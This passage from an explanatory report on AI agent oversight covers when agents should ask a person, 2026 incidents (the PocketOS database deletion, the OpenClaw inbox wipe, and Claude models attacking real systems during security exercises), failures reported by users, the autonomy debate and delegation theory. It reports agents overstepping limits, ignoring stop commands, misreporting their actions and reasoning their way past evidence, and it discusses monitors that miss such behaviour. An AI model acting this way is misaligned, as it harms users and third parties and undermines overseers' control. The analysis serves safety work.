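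When to ask also depends on the other agents. A question that one agent could have answered for itself may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that treats each agent separately can always produce the best order. An agent with plenty of other work may also benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while the person answers. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took pairs of tasks into account had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask.

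In the model, the person's answers are always correct, which is doubtful for someone answering their hundredth question of the day. Companies may respond to the shortage of human attention by having agents ask less often. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, has customer-service agents whose thresholds for involving a person can change when staff are busy. At those times, an agent might settle a complaint that it would otherwise refer to a person.

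#### Why an agent's questions can't replace review points

An agent asks only when it sees a reason to. The repository agent has searched the code, found no mention of the accounts scripts and concluded that nobody uses them, so it sees no reason to ask. A fixed review point applies whether or not the agent has doubts. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the principal before finishing went out of scope less often, but most of those that went out of scope and contacted the principal made contact only after their first violation.

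An agent's questions are also harder to answer well than they look. When a model in DelegationBench asked a simple permission question and received a plain "yes", it went ahead 97.5% of the time. But nearly half of the questions that received this reply offered alternatives, asked about timing or mixed a request for permission with a request for information. An engineer who clicks "yes" out of habit may leave the agent to guess what the "yes" meant.

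The company could combine the two by telling its agent to ask before deleting any script, while keeping the one-hour limit and the unmerged pull request for whatever that rule misses. If the agent follows the rule, it will ask the engineer about a few named files, and the engineer may think to call the accounts department. If it doesn't, those files will be in a list of several hundred deletions, and the engineer will have about ten minutes to find them.

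## Harm done within the limits

The company with the cluttered repository is invented, but in 2026 several agents did real damage while working on jobs with an obvious end, such as fixing a fault in a test system or suggesting which emails to delete. The people in charge had usually set some limit. For each case, we need to know which limits applied, which held, what went wrong within them, and what further limit would have helped.

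### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Jer Crane, gives the sequence:

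1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.
2. It found that two credentials didn't match, and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume.
3. It looked for an access token (a password for software) and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

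Most of the limits on the agent were stated limits. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, but the agent had sent its command to a hosting company, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion, although its purpose clearly did. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

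Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model wrote it afterwards, for an angry user, and a model can produce a plausible account of a mistake without access to what led to it. The mistaken guess is still believable because agents often fail to distinguish staging from production, as Abdelwahab observes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side of the story.

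The token's permissions were the only enforced limit, and they were far too loose. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything. Crane blames Railway for not offering narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

A timeout wouldn't have stopped the deletion, which took nine seconds, less than any useful timeout. A step limit or spending cap wouldn't have stopped it either, because it took one step and cost almost nothing. A token restricted to the staging environment would have prevented it, and so would a rule in Railway's software requiring a person to confirm each deletion.

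An undo period would also have worked. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but it carried out commands from other software at once. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so even an hour's delay would have been enough. Railway (2026) has since applied the 48-hour period to those commands too. The delay doesn't depend on the agent's judgement or on anyone approving actions in advance. However, someone has to notice the loss in time, and a company that uses its accounts scripts once a year would not notice within 48 hours that they were gone.

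On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, which had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the data and helped the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full. The deletion therefore turned out to be reversible, but the firms had already been through a weekend of disruption.

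### Summer Yue's inbox

Two months earlier, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected OpenClaw to a personal email account. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions by chat message. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that the agent is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to fill the context window, and the harness dropped the instruction to wait when it compressed the conversation. Wang and colleagues later reproduced this failure in their email experiment. *The world's largest tech gathering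 is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The mistake is easy to make because problems caused by a full context window don't show up in tests on an inbox too small to fill it.

Yue's attempts to interrupt the agent also failed. In screenshots quoted by Futurism, the agent writes that it will trash everything older than 15 February that isn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue replied "Do not do that", told it to stop and not do anything, then typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletions continued until Yue ran to the computer and killed the program.

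OpenClaw did have a stop command. PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue that said the word "stop" would have ended the run, but Yue had sent only longer messages, which the harness apparently passed to the model as ordinary conversation. The next day's release notes from OpenClaw (2026) add "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list of stop commands, so two of Yue's three messages would now work. The list will never cover everything a panicking person might type, but a button on the phone that made the harness end the run wouldn't depend on wording.

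Of the three limits, the stated instruction and the remote stop both failed, and only killing the program at the computer worked. The most useful addition would have been an email login that let the agent read messages but not delete them. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent could still have done the task.

The evidence for the case is Yue's own posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the account to Yue. PC Gamer wondered in passing whether it was real. Experiments have also shown the problem with compressed instructions, and the change OpenClaw made supports the lesson about the stop command.

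### Security exercises on real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the result. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a longer assessment in September.

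All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left it connected, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported.

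| Model | What it did to real systems | How it responded to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database of customer data | Recognised that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used credentials taken from one of them | Considered that it might be on the real internet, decided it wasn't, and continued |
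| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | First decided that the internet was a replica, but later realised the truth and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it tried and failed to abort the task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

Anthropic reports that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". It found no sign that they had other goals, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. If that is right, a shorter horizon would have made no difference, because the agents attacked strangers only to get the flag.

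#### A limit that existed only in the instructions

Anthropic thought the isolation of the test environment enforced a limit, but the only limit in force was a sentence in the prompt, and that sentence described the environment rather than stating a rule. An agent that reads "you do not have internet access" and then reaches a website has reason to think the website is fake, whereas "do not access the internet" would give it a reason to stop. None of the four prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now asks testing partners to phrase boundaries as rules (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

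The false description doesn't fully explain what happened. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of operations than of alignment, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

The change came partly from rerunning the models from midway through the original runs, with some of the evidence altered. When Anthropic made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might cause harm but attacked about as often as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw each result without the run's history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic therefore thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it carry on, and calls this biased reasoning.

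Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that its target was real but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped, but this seems partly due to luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

#### How often it happens

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

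The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate the harm they would do to real systems. In another case, however, Mythos 5 said the same about a real environment, so this offers little reassurance.

The July search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. That is how often an agent both got into this situation and did harm in it, while the 80% figure is how often one model did harm once researchers had put it there. Neither figure is a rate for everyday use, where nobody tells the agent to attack anything and Anthropic's usual safeguards are on. The July search missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

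#### What would have stopped the attacks

Unlike the PocketOS deletion, these runs were long, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Someone who inspected the work after an hour or two might have noticed traffic to real websites, but nobody did. The first three incidents dated back as far as April, and the fourth happened in January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

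Anthropic now wants its partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, state what is in scope, make sure the task can be solved, and run a live monitor that ends the run if the agent leaves its scope. Solvability matters because an agent whose target is offline has nothing useful to do inside the boundary, so it will tend to look outside. The case of the early version of Opus 4.6 suggests also adding a reliable way for the agent to give up.

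A monitor can repeat the agent's mistake. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old records, the live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught this behaviour. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A human reviewer who relied on the agent's own summary could easily make the same error.

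Better isolation wouldn't solve the whole problem. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

### Harm through an ordinary web form

An agent can also act on the wrong system even when nobody has told it to attack anything. Suppose a developer tests whether an agent can fill in web forms, and the agent submits an invented tip about a murder through a real police website. The agent has completed its task, but the police may spend hours on a false lead.

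Cutting off the agent's internet access would prevent this, but it would also make many agents useless. A narrower limit would let an agent read websites but not submit anything to them, or give it a copy of the site to practise on. An agent can use a browser to file a complaint, accuse someone of murder or place an order, although people tend to think of browsing as read-only.

### What users complain about

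The PocketOS deletion, Yue's inbox and the security exercises became public because they were dramatic or because a company searched its records. For everyday failures, researchers rely on what users notice and choose to report. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Microsoft collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a model to identify 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. These posts described 6,623 failures. The table gives some of the 23 categories.

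| What the user reported | Share of the 6,623 failures |
|---|---|
| The agent kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| It ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| It reported actions it hadn't taken | 10.3% |
| It did work outside the task's scope | 7.5% |
| It stopped before the task was done | 4.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| It asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

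A timeout or spending cap directly addresses the largest category. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase one post in which an agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A cap on steps would have ended that run much sooner. But these limits do little about the agents that ignored instructions or left the task's scope, and tighter limits would probably add to the 4.5% that stopped too soon.

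The percentages are shares of reported failures, so they don't mean that agents go out of scope in 7.5% of tasks. Nobody knows how many tasks these users ran without trouble. We also can't tell from these shares which failures are the most common, because the data include only failures that someone noticed and wrote about.

Suppose agents get stuck 2,000 times in 100,000 tasks and quietly go out of scope 4,000 times. Users notice 90% of the stuck agents but only 10% of the scope violations, and they write one Reddit post for every hundred failures they notice. Reddit would have 18 posts about stuck agents and 4 about scope violations, although scope violations were twice as common.

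Mittal and colleagues found evidence of this problem in a survey of 73 experienced users. Each user read descriptions of five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. Ranking the failures by how many users had experienced them showed almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but it made up only 1.3% of the reported failures. The survey is limited too, because only 14 to 17 people rated each category.

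The users also thought that the most serious failures were the hardest to notice. If the users are right, posts will under-represent those failures. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

People rarely post about an unnecessary question, which takes only a few seconds to answer, but they do post about a deleted folder. The posts therefore don't show that agents ask too little 3.5 times as often as they ask too much. A single detailed post can still show that a certain kind of failure happens and how it unfolds.

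In the survey, the most common longer-term remedy described by users who had experienced a failure was changing the agent's instructions (36% of remedies). Those who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest changing its permissions. Rewording an instruction is quick and may well help, but PocketOS and Yue had both already written instructions.

### How failures inside limits happen

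Four problems recur in these cases: fast actions that are hard to reverse, false beliefs about the environment the agent is working in, more access than the job needs, and a task pursued too literally. The PocketOS deletion involved all four, and removing any one would probably have prevented the loss.

Speed matters less by itself than in combination with how long people take to notice:

| Case | How the harm happened | When someone noticed |
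|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | One command, in nine seconds | Within ten minutes |
| Yue's inbox | A series of deletions | Immediately |
| Security exercises | Attacks during runs of 10 to 34 hours | Up to seven months later |

Crane and Yue noticed quickly because the data the agents damaged was theirs. In the security exercises, agents harmed third parties, and Anthropic had no missing files of its own to notice. A 48-hour undo period protects the principal well but does almost nothing for a third party who doesn't know anything has happened. Agents that can affect third parties therefore need limits that take effect before they act.

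A well-meaning agent can cause harm if it has a false belief about its setting. An agent that would never knowingly delete live data will still delete it if it thinks the data are test data. Better instructions about what is forbidden don't correct this mistake, and the Mythos 5 reruns suggest that somewhat better evidence may not either. A login that works only in staging prevents the agent from deleting live data whatever it believes.

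Excess access is hard to remove because an agent's access includes everything it can find. Nobody gave the PocketOS agent a token for its task, but it could read a file that contained one. A list of the permissions the company meant to grant would have looked safe because the token would not have been on it. Similarly, nobody had planned for the open internet connection in the exercises. To find out what an agent can reach, someone has to search its environment as the agent would.

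In the last pattern, an agent meets an obstacle and looks for another way to the goal. The PocketOS agent met a credential that didn't match, and at least two of the models in the security exercises couldn't reach their intended target. These agents treated the obstacle as part of the task, where a person might have reported it and stopped. That persistence is often what makes an agent useful, but instructions like "fix this" and "find the flag" don't include an acceptable way to fail. The company with the repository could tell its agent that a list of files it couldn't classify counts as finished work. The agent would then list an unexplained script in the accounts folder instead of deleting it.

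## How much autonomy to grant

Suppose the repository agent has run once every working day for three months, and an engineer has reviewed every deletion it proposed without finding a bad one. Someone now suggests letting the agent merge its own changes. Some researchers would keep a person in control however good the record was, while others would base the decision on the record. Still others think that the drawbacks of tight limits outweigh their benefits, or that an agent has to rely mostly on its own judgement because no limit can cover every case.

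### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* examines what happens to 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, as a user gives an agent more control. Some results are mixed, since a more autonomous agent can also be more helpful. But the risks to safety, security and privacy all rise, partly because steps that seem safe individually can combine into something harmful. The paper finds no clear benefit from full autonomy to offset these risks and favors semi-autonomous systems.

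One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. This is a good argument for an independent check before an irreversible action, but a weaker one for having a person check everything, because the people needed other warning systems to find the error.

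The paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. Coding agents routinely write and run code, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on the constraints. An agent in a secure sandbox with an enforced timeout would fall outside the proposed ban even if nobody was watching it. The paper's position therefore allows a lot of unattended work, and it doesn't help the company choose between a one-hour and a ten-hour timeout.

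Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, object to AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They offer twelve arguments, ranging from human extinction to job losses, and reject the idea that the ban could expire as the technology improves. They also answer six arguments from the other side:

| Argument for full autonomy | Reply |
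|---|---|
| People are a bottleneck, so removing them would speed up progress | People would lose their own autonomy and sense of value |
| Developers can make AI friendly from the start | They already try, but training for helpfulness partly conflicts with training for harmlessness |
| Laws and company protocols manage the risks | They help but don't guarantee safety |
| Agents can adapt their behaviour to support people's goals | An agent that can change its goals may stop doing so |
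| A truly autonomous agent would be ethical, as Kant's theory implies | People are autonomous and often behave unethically |
| AI can't become fully autonomous | Tests have already found models departing from the goals people gave them |

On bottlenecks, Adewumi and colleagues accept that removing people might be faster but argue that the speed isn't worth it. A company with impatient competitors may disagree. Most of their other replies show that nobody can guarantee the safety of full autonomy. That supports oversight today, but the case for a permanent ban also depends on the claim that no future evidence could be good enough. They also point to a sharp rise in reported AI incidents after early 2023, but AI use was growing quickly too, so the rise doesn't show that each use became more dangerous.

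### Autonomy that an agent earns

The Singapore Consensus is more flexible in its tenth principle, on human oversight. If agents demonstrate reliability, people can relax the approval requirements, so agents earn autonomy instead of getting it by default. Under this principle, developers should adjust an agent's autonomy using data about its performance rather than set it once.

This lets the company start with a job where mistakes do little harm, learn how the agent behaves, and stop spending an engineer's time on reviews that never find anything. The company can also tighten the limits again if the agent gets worse.

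But the principle doesn't specify how much reliability is enough or how a company should measure it. A company under pressure to save money could treat almost any month without incidents as a demonstration of reliability. The report acknowledges that governance lags behind how developers grant and adjust autonomy in practice.

### What tight limits cost

The best-known argument that AIs with limited autonomy will be outcompeted comes from the writer Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives people information to act on, while an agent AI takes actions itself. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. They are worth more economically, because a person who has to approve each action is slow and expensive. They will also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how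 long to think can learn more than one that only answers questions.

This is a strong argument against approving every action, but a much weaker one against a timeout. An agent with an hour to work can still choose its own experiments during that hour. In the earlier example, lengthening runs from 30 minutes to two hours raised the number of agents an engineer could supervise only from 6 to 7.7. Abolishing the reviews would remove the limit on that number, so competitors have far more to gain from that than from longer runs. Competitive pressure will therefore fall mainly on the part of oversight that uses people's time.

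In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) favour stronger regulation but also accept that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the main reason for using agents.

How much autonomy an agent can handle depends on how often its principal can tolerate failure. Anthropic concluded from its usage study that models can already handle more autonomy than users give them. METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 seems to support this, since users rarely let Claude Code work for even 45 minutes at a stretch. But that figure is for tasks the model completes only half the time. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. That assumption is doubtful and newer models do better, but the gap between five hours and four minutes shows why a capable agent may still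 need frequent checks.

### Relying on the agent's judgement

Rules also fail in situations nobody foresaw. The wording of the PocketOS agent's rule didn't cover the command that deleted the database, but an agent with good judgement would have seen what the rule was for.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude describing the values and behaviour it wants from the model. In it, the company says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation and can defeat their purpose when followed rigidly. Economists have noticed the same difficulty with employees, because qualities such as prudence are hard to measure and therefore hard to write into a contract. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in organisations' decisions, draws on this finding.

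Judgement is hard to measure in an agent too. The PocketOS agent and the models that attacked real systems during security exercises were all versions of Claude, so Anthropic's preference for judgement didn't prevent those cases. An enforced limit on network access would have stopped Mythos 5 even though it had judged the real network to be fake.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic combines reliance on judgement with a few absolute prohibitions and asks Claude not to undermine human oversight. Anthropic expects to allow more autonomy as trust grows, so in practice its approach is close to earned autonomy. The disagreement is mostly about what will protect people in situations nobody planned for.

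*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) suggests that it is rational for a principal to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if their values are almost identical. But delegating a particular type of decision can be rational even with moderate misalignment, if the agent is sufficiently more knowledgeable or capable than the principal. Limiting an agent's tasks therefore reduces how well aligned it needs to be, so the company can trust the repository agent with old test files without having to trust it with the payroll.

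### A formal test of discretion

In the late 1970s, the economist Bengt Holmström studied how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than the principal but wants something different. In the standard version of the problem, which Anesi and Seidmann (2011) describe in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, the principal can't pay the agent to behave differently and can only choose which decisions to allow. This version suits AI agents because paying them wouldn't change what they do.

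Suppose an agent decides how much to spend on computing for each job. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 dollars, and only the agent knows it. The agent always prefers to spend 300 dollars more than the right amount. In thousands of dollars, the right amount is uniform on 0 to 1, and the agent's bias, b, is 0.3. The loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

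The principal has three main options:

- **Full discretion.** The agent overspends by 0.3 every time, so the loss is 0.3² = 0.09.
- **No discretion.** The principal fixes spending at the average, 0.5. The expected loss is the variance of the right amount, 1/12, or about 0.083.
- **A cap of 1 − b = 0.7.** When the right amount is below 0.4, the agent overspends by 0.3 as before. Otherwise, it spends exactly 0.7. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.09, plus 0.018 from the cases where the cap applies, which comes to 0.054.

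The best cap is 0.7 because it applies when the right amount is between 0.4 and 1, and the average of those amounts is 0.7. A lower cap would be too low on average in the cases where it applied, and a higher one would be too high.

For any bias up to 0.5, the expected loss with the best cap is b² − 4b³/3:

| Agent's bias | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no discretion | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
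|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The table supports earned autonomy, because the best cap rises as the agent's preferences get closer to the principal's. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, gives this as one of Holmström's general findings. The table also shows that too much caution can be harmful, since with a bias of 0.1, refusing all discretion is over eight times as bad as allowing full discretion. Still, if the agent has any bias, some cap is always better than none.

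A simple cap isn't always the best rule. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that a cap remains best if the agent's bias changes only a little with the situation. If the bias changes a lot, the principal may do better to offer just two options, such as a small budget and a large one. Anesi and Seidmann found that when only a few situations are possible, a slightly larger bias usually doesn't shrink the set of decisions the principal should allow. So granting more freedom as trust grows is a reasonable guide, but not every small gain in trust should loosen a limit.

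### What the model takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias. Suppose the company thinks the bias is 0.1 and sets a cap of 0.9, but the bias is really 0.4. The expected loss is 0.102, which is worse than allowing no discretion. If the company makes the opposite mistake and sets a cap of 0.6 for an agent with a bias of 0.1, the expected loss is 0.027, which is three times the loss under the right cap but still much better than no discretion. Compared with the right cap, too much trust adds 0.027 to the loss in this example and too little adds 0.018, so a company that can't tell which kind of agent it has should lean towards the tighter limit.

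Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that a principal, such as a company, that is sufficiently averse to large errors does better to set the same cap for all its agents than to try to sort them by offering different terms to each kind.

Uncertainty about the job, by contrast, is a reason for looser limits. Laussel and Long (2019) studied how much freedom voters should give a politician and found that the permitted range should widen as the state of the world becomes more uncertain, because the agent's knowledge is more useful when the principal has less idea what the right decision is. When a company gives a new kind of task to a new agent, the agent's unfamiliarity is a reason for tighter limits and the task's unpredictability is a reason for looser ones. The model can't show which reason is stronger without numbers.

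The cap also has to be enforced reliably. With a bias of 0.4, the best cap gives a loss of 0.075, compared with 0.083 for no discretion. If the agent gets around the cap more than about one time in ten and then spends whatever it likes, the company would do better to set the amount itself. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions could easily fail that often.

A limit can also fail without anyone breaking it. *Behavioural feasible set* applies an economic distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. An AI system that chooses which options managers see and how to describe them can gain real authority even if the managers still approve every decision. The engineer who reviews a list of deletions has formal authority over it, but if the agent has described the accounts scripts as "obsolete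 test files", it has in effect made the decision.

Finally, the model puts every decision on one scale, where a choice is bad only because it goes too far. This fits spending fairly well, but actions like deleting a live database need their own rule because they differ in kind from deleting a test file.

### What should count as evidence

Three months of daily runs is about 60 runs. If each run independently has the same chance of a bad deletion, 60 clean runs give 95% confidence that the chance is below about 5%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 clean runs, which would take twelve years at this rate.

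That calculation assumes that the engineer notices every bad deletion. If the engineer catches half of them, the agent could be making bad deletions in nearly 10% of runs and still have the same record. If the engineer catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, all 60 runs could look clean even if the agent made a bad deletion in 36% of them. A company should therefore test its reviewers with planted errors before it counts their approvals as evidence about the agent.

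The record also has to come from conditions similar to those the agent will work in. Gardhouse and colleagues describe Anthropic's experiments with an agent that ran an office vending machine. The first version lost money in Anthropic's offices. A later version, with better models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better there. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Users in both places could easily manipulate it, so a good record with one group didn't show how it would cope with another.

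One-hour runs without problems are weak evidence that the repository agent will do well overnight, when it could fill its context window and lose instructions. Its record on reviewed proposals is better evidence of how it would do if it could merge the same kinds of deletion itself, but it might behave differently when nobody will check its work. The company should widen one limit at a time, so that it can tell what caused any new problem. It should also collect fresh evidence after a change of model, because the old record describes a different agent.

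The hardest possibility to rule out is that an agent is behaving well to gain trust. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes an earlier economic model in which a misaligned AI behaves well to avoid detection. If the AI has an imperfect memory and the principal can test it often enough, the principal still gets the best possible result, because misaligned agents either slip up or keep behaving well. A company can't count on those conditions, especially if the agent can tell a test from real work. *Friend or Foe* therefore asks instead how to restrict an AI's discretion so that even a malicious one can do only limited harm. A clean record can justify trusting an agent with work where the company could survive the possible losses, but limits meant to prevent catastrophic losses have to work even if the record is misleading.

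### Who bears the risk

The amount of evidence needed also depends on whose losses count. Suppose that letting the agent merge its own changes saves the company $50 of an engineer's time per run, and that a bad deletion costs the company $1,000 and its customers another $20,000.

| Losses the company counts | Highest acceptable chance of a bad deletion per run | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 5% | About 60 |
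| Its own and its customers' | 0.24% | About 1,260 |

A company that considers only its own losses would remove the review after three months, but one that also considers its customers' losses would wait five years. Both have calculated correctly. The people who took their rental-car bookings through PocketOS's system had no say in its agent's permissions, and the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked didn't know about the exercises. A principal who takes most of the benefit and little of the risk will tend to grant too much autonomy, and competition will make this worse.

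One remedy is to make the principal pay for the harm, through liability or insurance. But the Singapore Consensus notes that methods for putting a price on agents' failures and assigning responsibility for them are still at an early stage.

Reducing the harm may be cheaper than gathering more evidence. Being able to restore any deleted file within an hour would do more to justify this agent's autonomy than several years without a bad deletion. A bad deletion might then cost everyone 500 dollars in total, so the company could accept a 10% chance of one per run, and 30 clean runs would be enough evidence.

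### What the rules require

The European Union's main rule on overseeing AI systems is Article 14 of its AI Act. As set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The article doesn't set a maximum running time.

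These requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

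Many agents will never have to comply with Article 14, because it covers only high-risk systems. These include systems used in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and safety components of certain products. An agent that clears out a code repository probably doesn't count as high-risk, even if it could delete a company's only copy of its accounts.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the rule will work well even where it applies. Someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger an automatic kill switch, but agents often work in situations nobody foresaw. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. The Act also requires developers to design oversight measures but barely obliges the organisations that use the systems to implement them, although those organisations are closest to what an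 agent does.

A timeout avoids the problem with triggers because it goes off whether or not anyone foresaw the danger. But it can leave work half done, so a system that used a timeout to meet Article 14 would still need a way to reach a safe state.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), deals with agents more directly. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and access at the planning stage, to require human approval at significant checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to introduce agents gradually while monitoring them. A case study on OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, recommends running kill switches outside the agent's reach.

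IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent "becomes impractical at scale", so it recommends auditing the oversight itself, including how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. The company could follow this advice by letting its agent merge deletions of automatically generated files, which are easy to recreate, while still requiring an engineer to approve the removal of any script.
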